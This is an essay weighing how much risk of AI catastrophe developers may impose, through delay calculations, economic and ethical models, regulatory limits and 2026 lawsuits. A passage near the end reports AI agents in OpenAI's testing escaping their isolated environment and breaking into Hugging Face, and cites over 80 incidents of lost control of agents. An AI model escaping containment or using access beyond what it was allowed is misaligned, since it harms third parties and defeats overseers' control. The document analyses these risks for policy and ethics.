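Suppose, generously, that superintelligent AI would end all death as soon as it arrived. About 0.7% of the people now alive would then die during a one-year delay, while extinction would kill all of them. If only people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If the risk starts at 10%, the extra year would need to bring it below about 9.3%.

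That threshold is lower if AI would prevent fewer deaths. If it would prevent only a quarter of them, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.2% of living people, so reducing the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay. Many of the cures AI might help find would also need years of clinical trials and manufacturing, even if the AI arrived a year earlier.

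Counting future generations lowers the threshold further. Extinction prevents all later people from living, while a year's delay only means they get AI's benefits slightly later. If extinction would prevent nine future lives for every person now alive, it is ten times as bad as the first calculation assumed, and the threshold falls to about 0.07 points. Anyone who expects humanity to last for many thousands of years should use a much larger number than nine. The main drawback of waiting would then be the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before AI could help prevent it.

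This calculation compares launching now with launching in a year. It does not show that one developer's pause would reduce the risk enough. If a less careful rival took the lead, the risk might not fall at all.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept in return for prosperity. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones says he made up the 1% for illustration.

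Jones measures the value of life in terms of consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and policymakers' usual figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times as much. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption, and g is the growth rate. At today's level of wealth the cost is 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. At a 2% yearly risk the cost is 12%, so they should shut it down at once.

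If people use the technology, they grow richer, so each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption. How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable (logarithmic utility), they should carry on for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. But many economists assume that extra consumption loses value faster, so that there is an upper limit to how good it can make life. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a standard choice, people should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and run a 4% risk of extinction.

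In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk when AI is adopted and calculates the highest risk worth taking. He compares rapid growth with infinite consumption, and considers the case where AI also raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
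| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Someone with a coefficient of 2 or 3 would not accept a 10% chance of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth, but would accept it for an extra century of life. Longer lives count for more because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk of death, while extra wealth soon brings little further benefit. If these coefficients are about right, the "broad material abundance" that Pachocki hopes for cannot justify the danger that Hubinger describes, but extraordinarily effective new therapies might.

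In this model, giving the future more weight can lower or raise the highest acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the limit falls to about 3% for a coefficient of 2 and below 1% for a coefficient of 3. If AI also doubles lifespans, the limit rises to about 91% for both coefficients. This is because all future generations would enjoy the longer lives, and the model's only alternative is never to adopt AI, which would deny them all that benefit.

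Jones's result therefore does not contradict the case for delay. Waiting a year does not deprive people born in 2200 of longer lives. Jones says that he left out the option of waiting until safety work lowers the risk, and that his calculations apply once the risk can fall no further. He also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would think extinction much worse, and they should accept less risk than his table suggests.

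Spending money to reduce the danger may be more useful than arguing over whether to accept it. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the fact that American policymakers value a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per head. How much to spend also depends on whether the spending reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even without counting future generations, and the average justified amount across his simulations is above 8%. The exceptions are mostly scenarios where the risk is low and the ways of reducing it are ineffective.

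### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about existential risk for more than two decades, allows the launch date to vary. He compares AI to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette. The operation could kill the patient or give them many more years, but without it they will still die, though later. Waiting for a better surgeon might help, but the disease could kill the patient first.

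In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching immediately rather than never would raise their life expectancy as long as (1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true of any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

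The 97% is a break-even point for life expectancy, not a recommendation. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. When he allows for this caution, the best launch dates usually move later, though not dramatically.

The results are much less extreme when a developer can wait for safety research. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times if people value all future years of life equally:

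| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk at the start | 50% risk at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits come when the risk starts high and research reduces it slowly. Waiting is pointless if research doesn't reduce the risk at all, and it can be short if research reduces the risk quickly.

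But the table probably overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. The actual rate isn't constant, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies that only about 0.7% of people will die in the coming year. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting is better under his formula only if the risk starts above about 19%. With the actual death rate, that threshold falls to about 6%. A developer who puts the risk at 10% should therefore launch at once under Bostrom's assumption, but wait a few years under the more realistic death rate.

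In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once superintelligent systems exist, because researchers can then test the actual systems. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on being able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom says that the leading companies are only a few months apart, which leaves any one of them little time to pause alone.

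Critics worry about how people will use Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom counts it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic expected people to quote it loosely in favour of speed, even though it sets aside almost all moral and practical problems. Bostrom says the analysis does not imply any particular policy, and he leaves future generations to later work. That omission matters a great deal, because *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks.

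### Precaution and irreversible harm

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where nobody can reliably estimate the probability of harm. Governments agreed to a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, and the philosopher Hans Jonas wanted bad forecasts to take priority over good ones. Under a strong version, Anthropic would have to show that superintelligence was safe before building it. It could not do this because, according to Hubinger, it has no plan yet for aligning such a system.

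The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version rules out everything, including precaution, an argument he makes most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A regulator who blocks a new drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others with the disease. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Bostrom makes a similar point about AI when he says "the baseline is not safe".

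This objection is convincing against a rule that considers only the risks of acting. It is weaker when a possible harm is permanent, and Sunstein himself defends a narrower principle for irreversible and catastrophic harms. A developer cannot take back a fatal system after launching it, but if it waits, it can still launch next year, when it knows more. Keeping that choice open therefore has value. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms are partly irreversible.

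Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of being fatal and a year of testing would catch half of all fatal systems. Testing would cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points, but the delay would lose 0.7% of living people's lives. The test would be worth waiting for even if it caught only one fatal system in ten. Bostrom reaches a compatible conclusion with a more detailed model, in which the developer does best by launching early if tests go well and later if they go badly. He adds that this works only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

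Waiting also does irreversible harm, because people die during a delay whom the technology might have saved. Bostrom warns, too, that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. But a ban is less final than extinction, because survivors could repeal it.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

Sceptics sometimes compare worries about AI to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises you an enormous reward if you hand over your wallet. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, they can always name a reward big enough to make paying worthwhile in expected value. Most people conclude that something has gone wrong when multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake can determine what they do.

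*Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that a 10% estimate does not have this problem. Ten percent is only slightly lower than the chance of throwing three heads in a row with a fair coin, and people routinely take precautions against much less likely dangers. The stakes don't have to be astronomical either. Jones's case for spending heavily on safety requires only a 1% risk and counts only the people alive today.

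Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. That reply is harder to apply to AI, because developers can describe how a system that pursues the wrong goals might cause a disaster, and not building the system would prevent that particular disaster.

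A developer who admits to a 10% risk of catastrophe but justifies it by a one-in-a-billion chance of securing a glorious future for trillions of people is multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff. The Pascal's mugging thought experiment gives reason to doubt that kind of reasoning.

### Should these estimates guide action at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think developers should not weigh a chance of AI catastrophe against the benefits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a probability deserves weight only if it comes from a record of similar past events or from a precise model, such as the one astronomers use for asteroids. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are based on neither, so they are personal judgements that differ by orders of magnitude.

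Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change the world more slowly than many developers do. They compare it to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because people had to reorganise their work around it. Organisations adopt new technology especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which gives people time to learn how to control it. They therefore favour making society more resilient through better defences and ordinary safety regulation. They oppose drastic measures such as limiting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, which would concentrate power and could make society more fragile.

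Their criticism of the numbers is hard to answer. The estimates by LeCun and Yampolskiy differ by a factor of about ten thousand, and a plausible change in one assumption can reverse the advice from Jones's and Bostrom's models. But the slow adoption they expect would offer less protection against the danger that worries Hubinger and Marks most. Recursive self-improvement could happen inside a developer's own data centres, without any hospital, bank or factory adopting anything.

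A developer that ignores its risk estimate still has to choose how fast to proceed. It can at least check how accurate the estimate would need to be. Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. If AI would end all death and only people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile when the risk is above about 7%, so a developer that cannot tell 3% from 20% does not know whether to wait. If AI would prevent only a quarter of deaths, the delay is worthwhile above about 2%, and the same developer should wait because both 3% and 20% are above that threshold.

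## What does a developer owe the people it puts at risk?

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a dangerous heart operation. But a surgeon who is sure that an operation offers the best odds still needs the patient's permission, and the patient can refuse for reasons the surgeon finds foolish. A developer that launched superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk without asking them. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. If risk imposition can wrong people, a developer may act wrongly even when the expected value of its work is good.

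### A right not to be put at risk

Suppose someone loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out. Most people think the shooter has still wronged the stranger. David McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), argues that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), explains the wrong as a loss of freedom. He compares imposing a risk to laying traps on land that someone has to cross, which leaves them fewer safe paths even if they miss every trap.

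By Oberdiek's reasoning, a risk of extinction is unusually bad because it leaves people no safe option. Someone who fears flying can take a train, and someone who fears a chemical plant can sometimes move away, but nobody could escape a superintelligent system that turned against people.

The usual objection is that such a right would forbid ordinary activities like driving, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk and can't get the consent of everyone on the route. Defenders often reply that a good enough reason can override the right, but that whoever overrides it then owes the other person something, such as compensation. Compulsory car insurance is a rough example, because it allows people to drive but requires them to have cover for compensating those they injure.

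After extinction, nobody would be left to compensate. Even a smaller catastrophe could bankrupt whoever caused it. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A developer could compensate people in advance, for instance by giving the public a share of its profits now, but that would not satisfy people who would rather refuse both the money and the risk.

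Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, has a better answer to the problem of driving. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, then allows exceptions for risks that are part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger one another, but they all get to use the roads, and licences and speed limits keep the arrangement reasonably fair. People who don't drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries. Where they bear too much risk for too little benefit, as children on busy streets often do, they have grounds for complaint under Hansson's test.

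A 10% risk of extinction currently fails this test. Anthropic's staff expose a farmer in Malawi to a chance of death and face no comparable risk from the farmer. The staff get salaries and shares, while the farmer has no say in the rules and may eventually get better medicine, though nobody has promised it. For someone with 75 years left to live, a 10% chance of death means an expected loss of seven and a half years, so the benefits would have to be very large and very secure.

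At 0.01%, the same person loses less than three days. A malaria vaccine that worked well could make up for that many times over. Hansson's test depends on fairness as well as on size, so the developer would still have to share the benefits and accept common rules. But a developer could conceivably pass.

### Prospects beforehand or complaints afterwards

Oberdiek thinks some risks violate no one's rights. He asks whether the person who takes a risk could justify it to each person who bears it. This approach comes from contractualism, a moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, which holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. Contractualists weigh each person's complaint separately, so they don't add up a million small complaints to outweigh one grave one.

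They disagree, however, about whether to assess people's complaints before or after the outcome is known. Johann Frick illustrates the disagreement in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent disability. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death. Any parent thinking only of their own child might well choose the second. But about 1,000 children would then die, and each would have a graver complaint than any child with a disability. Frick argues for the *ex ante* view, on which each person's prospects beforehand are what matter, and so favours the second vaccine. Supporters of the *ex post* view think the complaints of the eventual victims should decide.

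This dispute matters less for extinction than for vaccines. In the vaccine case, each child is very likely to live, but the children's fates are independent, so some will almost certainly die. In an extinction, everybody dies together, so the chance that there will be any victims is the same as each person's chance of being one, whether that is 10% or 0.01%.

Contractualism considers people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. If it also discounts each complaint by the chance that there will be a victim, it has the odd result that a 0.01% chance of human extinction is less serious than allowing driving, because road accidents are certain to kill people (about 1.2 million a year) and the extinction risk would most likely kill no one. But the expected death toll from that risk is about 820,000, and the entire human future is also at stake. A developer should not rely on a theory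 that leaves out both facts.

Frick's approach does show that people stand to gain very different amounts, which expected value hides. Suppose again that superintelligence would end all death, and that it could be launched now or in a year. A healthy 20-year-old has roughly a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying in that year, so the delay is in their interest if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. An 85-year-old's chance of dying is closer to 1 in 12, so the cut would have to be about eight points. A patient with weeks to live might accept almost any risk of extinction for an immediate launch.

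If the risk is 10% and a year's delay would halve it, the 20-year-old should want to wait and the other two should not, so no launch date is best for all three. Because contractualists don't add up complaints, some might have to side with the dying patient against billions of healthy people. They could avoid that conclusion by distinguishing harming people from failing to help them, and argue that a dying patient has a claim to treatment but not to treatment that endangers everyone else. If the risk is 0.01%, most of the conflict disappears, because even a delay that removed all the risk would improve a person's odds by only 0.01 percentage points. Nearly every adult would then do better if the developer launched at once, provided that the AI would end death.

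### The limits for nuclear plants and aircraft

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have had to decide how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised 1992), Britain's Health and Safety Executive said it would tolerate at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a large industrial plant killing any given member of the public, and it called 1 in a million broadly acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal in 1986 that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. American and European aviation authorities expect designers to show that any failure that would destroy an airliner has a chance of no more than about 1 in a billion per hour of flight.

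| Risk | Rough chance |
| --- | --- |
| Death of a member of the public from a British industrial plant, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| The same, "broadly acceptable" | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Severe damage to an American reactor's core, regulator's benchmark | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Any one catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| Extinction, at 10% over ten years | 1 in 100 a year |
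| Extinction, at 0.01% over ten years | 1 in 100,000 a year |

Hubinger's estimate is about a hundred times Britain's upper limit. A risk of 0.01% over a decade would be within that limit, though still ten times what the regulator considered broadly acceptable. The contrast with aviation is greater, even though airline passengers choose to fly. If an airliner has a hundred possible catastrophic failures, each meeting the standard, a ten-hour flight carries a total risk of about 1 in a million. A 10% risk is 100,000 times as high.

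These limits are for accidents that kill one person or a few hundred. British guidance from 2001 is stricter about larger accidents and suggests that the chance of one killing 50 or more people should be less than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the acceptable chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. The guidance was not meant for accidents this large. No one could show that an AI system met such a limit either, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be vastly larger, as Ord and colleagues explain.

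AI developers also lack the decades of data on component failures that aircraft designers use to calculate failure rates. And strict risk limits can do harm, as Sunstein warns about precaution in general. A risk limit set too low for AI could delay medicines that would save many more people than the limit protects.

Two features of these systems could apply to AI even without a numerical risk limit. First, operators must satisfy an independent regulator before they start a plant, so critics don't have to prove it dangerous. Second, British law requires operators to keep reducing a risk that is already below the limit until the cost of further reduction is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

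### Is any risk of catastrophe acceptable?

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped make today's AI possible, takes the strictest position. In an October open letter, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small but never zero.

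The letter's rejection of any level of risk is Bengio's own, although it is not in the text of his speech to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. Altman and Amodei also addressed the Council that day, and Bengio says their speeches were very similar to his. He then calls for slowing down and rejects any level of risk. His next paragraph is just "We have a choice in front of us", after which he adds, "Those are Sam's exact words." This could be misread as crediting Altman with the rejection of risk too, but Bengio is almost certainly attributing only the line about choice to him, since he goes straight on to discuss whether company leaders really believe they have one.

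Taken literally, that standard is impossible. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere could not have met it, and a world without advanced AI also faces pandemics and nuclear war. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* asks for a more workable standard. Developers would have to satisfy outside experts about a system's safety before training it and again before releasing it. Governments would license frontier AI and require liability insurance, as they do in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, where regulators accept small risks.

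Bengio's claim is more plausible if it means that no developer may accept a risk of catastrophe on everyone else's behalf. That is compatible with Amodei's view that the risk can never be zero. But "very small" needs a numerical threshold, or at least someone outside the company to decide what counts. A very small risk is also something Amodei hopes for in the future. He estimates a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which no regulator of aircraft or reactors would call small.

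### The duty to warn

At a minimum, a developer owes people the truth about the danger. Manufacturers generally have a legal duty to warn customers about hazards that are not obvious, so that customers can take care or buy something else. But a warning does less for people who cannot avoid the hazard, so the developer also has to reduce the danger itself.

People who can't avoid a danger individually may still be able to act through their governments. This is the best argument for what Amodei and Altman did at the UN Security Council, where both asked governments to set safeguards and Altman said that "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with the companies that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser,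 said that worries about control did not justify pausing AI or constraining it with new global governance.

With Kratsios's answer, the government with the most power over the companies declined to act on their warning in the way they had asked. A developer remains responsible for what it does after warning people. Even if the public's elected representatives have now accepted the risk, a government's refusal to forbid something does not make it right, and American voters cannot consent for the other 96% of humanity.

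A useful warning also has to be specific. An official can do little with the statement that AI might kill everyone, but might use a record of recent failures to decide which tests to require. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is accurate, OpenAI was much more open about the risk of catastrophe than about its own failures in testing.

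### Who should decide?

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, thinks heads of AI companies should not decide how fast AI advances. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's proposal for slowing AI development, which includes placing outside evaluators inside each company. He grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but says it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public" when Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

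Karpf objects most strongly to letting the industry shape its own regulation. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks have these supervisors only because the government requires them, under threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the AI evaluators. If the companies' funders pay them competitive salaries, they are not independent, but if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned large fees from Enron while auditing it and failed to stop one of the biggest frauds in American history.

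Karpf's criticism of voluntary oversight is persuasive, even for a company whose leaders are entirely sincere. His point that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic is less persuasive, because any company that adopts a good practice early will benefit when the law requires its rivals to catch up. Karpf calls the proposals potentially good ideas and says Amodei wants outside evaluation to be mandatory. So they disagree mainly about who should write the rules and whether to trust companies in the meantime. Karpf notes that Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, has said the agency could do much more under existing law to hold AI companies liable for harm.

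The companies say they want governments involved. OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Reuters that governments have "an important role to play in setting robust safety standards", but said the standards should apply to the whole industry. This is reasonable, but a company can say it sincerely while knowing that no such standards are coming soon.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Sceptics have long accused AI companies of using their warnings as advertising, since a product that might destroy the world must be powerful. Altman's remarks in 2015 made this easier to suspect. The nonprofits in Irreplaceable Education Fund's lawsuit quote him as saying that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that "In the meantime, there will be great companies created." Karpf observes that people tend to interpret such statements based on what they already think of the speaker.

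Bengio addressed the accusation at the UN, saying that he understood the distrust but that many independent experts had confirmed the recent misbehaviour of AI agents. Their confirmation is good evidence that the companies did not invent the problem. Hugging Face, for example, had no reason to help OpenAI advertise. The incidents show that developers lose control of present systems in limited ways, but they don't show that the risk of extinction is 10%. How much worse the loss of control could get is still a matter of judgement.

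The warnings can also now harm the companies that make them, because plaintiffs quote them in court. A company that was only trying to impress investors would probably have stopped by now. Frightening remarks made in 2015 or 2023 carried very little risk for the speaker, so they are weaker evidence of sincerity than statements from the autumn of 2026.

Regulatory capture is a different accusation, and it can be true even if the warnings are too. A company may honestly fear catastrophe and still favour rules that it can afford and a start-up cannot. Bengio's licences and compulsory insurance could put start-ups at that disadvantage, although he does not run a frontier developer. The remedy is to examine who would pay for each rule and what risk it would reduce, not to dismiss the danger because the people describing it have something to gain.

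### Negligence and recklessness

Lawyers distinguish a person who should have noticed a danger from one who noticed it and went ahead. A driver who misses a red light while adjusting the radio is negligent, because they failed to take the care a reasonable person would, while a driver who sees the light and speeds through it is reckless. American criminal codes commonly define recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

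An American judge, Learned Hand, put negligence into a formula in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a precaution would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At the American value that Jones uses, $100,000 per person, it would be worth taking at any cost below $820 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. If the whole risk were only 0.01%, removing it would still be worth about $8 trillion, or four times the value that Anthropic was seeking in its share offering. American figures overstate what the world as a whole could pay, but even a tenth of these sums would justify a great deal of testing.

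It is harder to say whether a frontier developer is reckless. Leaders who publish estimates of 10% or 25% can't deny knowing of a substantial risk, but they can deny disregarding it, since they spend money on safety work and sometimes hold models back. They can also argue that the risk is justified by the benefits, or because rivals would do worse. Applying the law's definition therefore raises the same disputes about expected value and counterfactual effects.

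A developer who agrees with LeCun that the risk is below 0.01% is not reckless, because they aren't consciously taking a substantial risk. They could still be negligent if a reasonable person in their position would have taken the contrary evidence more seriously.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 on grounds including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General wants Altman to pay personally for "reckless and willful conduct" and "utter disregard for the risk to human life". The case was initially about harm to ChatGPT's users, but in September Florida also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, as reported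 in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

### The November lawsuits

Ordinary negligence claims come after an injury, so they are useless against extinction. Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in November 2026 rely instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order businesses to stop unlawful practices. Both also include a claim that AI developers are creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights the whole community shares, such as public safety.

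Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the broader suit on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the four nonprofits call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, the development of superintelligence, and the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

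The companies' own warnings are central to this case. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners cite them as evidence that the danger is real, quoting Amodei's 25% estimate, Musk's "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". After describing the leaders' predictions of disaster, they write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They also argue that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products as inevitable.

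The case will be hard to win. Private groups can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, so the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI, as ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. But a judge may hesitate to halt a whole industry over a harm that has not happened, when Congress has chosen not to. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone can sue before a disaster happens. No defendant had responded in court by the day after the filing.

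California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI alone on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from the models it was testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

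Bonta says that OpenAI could hardly be surprised by an AI-powered cyberattack, because it had been warning about them for nearly a decade. He contrasts those warnings with the company's assurances that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, which he says misled customers and the public. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from the alleged violations and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua.

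Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta promoted the new case in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*). The court has not yet ruled on either November suit.

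California has the stronger case because it concerns an attack that has already happened, one company's conduct, and specific promises the company may have broken. But California's success would probably make testing safer without settling the nonprofits' question of whether anyone may build superintelligence.

### Does liability reward silence?

If plaintiffs can use every honest warning against the person who gave it, company lawyers will advise their clients to give fewer. In the nonprofits' suit, Amodei has supplied more damaging evidence than Meta's Mark Zuckerberg because he was more candid. The nonprofits quote Amodei's 25%, but the strongest statement from Zuckerberg in their list of warnings is that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns". Zuckerberg's caution did not keep Meta out of the lawsuit, though.

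The effect depends on what makes a company liable. A company benefits from staying silent if it is liable only for risks it admitted to knowing about. It benefits much less if it is liable for risks a reasonable developer would have known about. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so its opinions about the risk hardly matter. Bonta's claim about misleading assurances is the least likely to discourage warnings, since OpenAI could have avoided it by describing its testing accurately.

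Public silence also gives a company limited protection if its staff discuss the dangers in private. American tobacco companies denied for decades that smoking caused cancer, and their internal documents later helped plaintiffs show that the companies had known it did. AI companies might respond by discouraging staff from writing down their fears, which would be worse than public silence because it would also keep the warnings from managers.

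Existing rules already protect some people who fix hazards or report mistakes. California generally does not let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove that the owner was negligent, since owners might otherwise leave the hazard in place. American pilots who promptly report accidentally breaking a rule to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A law for AI could protect good-faith predictions and prompt incident reports in the same way, while leaving companies liable for false assurances and careless tests. It should also cover individual employees, because Hubinger and Marks posted their warnings in a personal capacity, and their employer's lawyers could easily ask the next researcher not to post any.

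## Is it a good reason that someone worse would build it anyway?

A developer accused of gambling with other people's lives can reply that refusing to build would not protect anyone, because someone less careful would build the same technology. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that only this kind of reason could justify trying to develop superintelligence. He wrote the essay in November 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He thinks the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future is in double-digit percentages, and that its medical and economic benefits do not currently justify that risk. He thinks even people who cared only about themselves would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safety research.

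### The argument in full

1. Someone will build superintelligent AI fairly soon, whether or not this company does.
2. How dangerous it is will depend partly on who builds it.
3. This company would build it more safely, or use it better, than whoever would otherwise take its place.
4. By taking part, the company has a real chance of shaping the outcome.
5. Taking part does not add more danger, for instance by speeding up the race, than it removes.
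6. A company may build something that could kill everyone if doing so makes it less likely that everyone dies.

If all six claims are true, the company is morally permitted to build the technology. The first five are predictions, but the sixth is a moral principle that someone could reject even if they accepted all the predictions.

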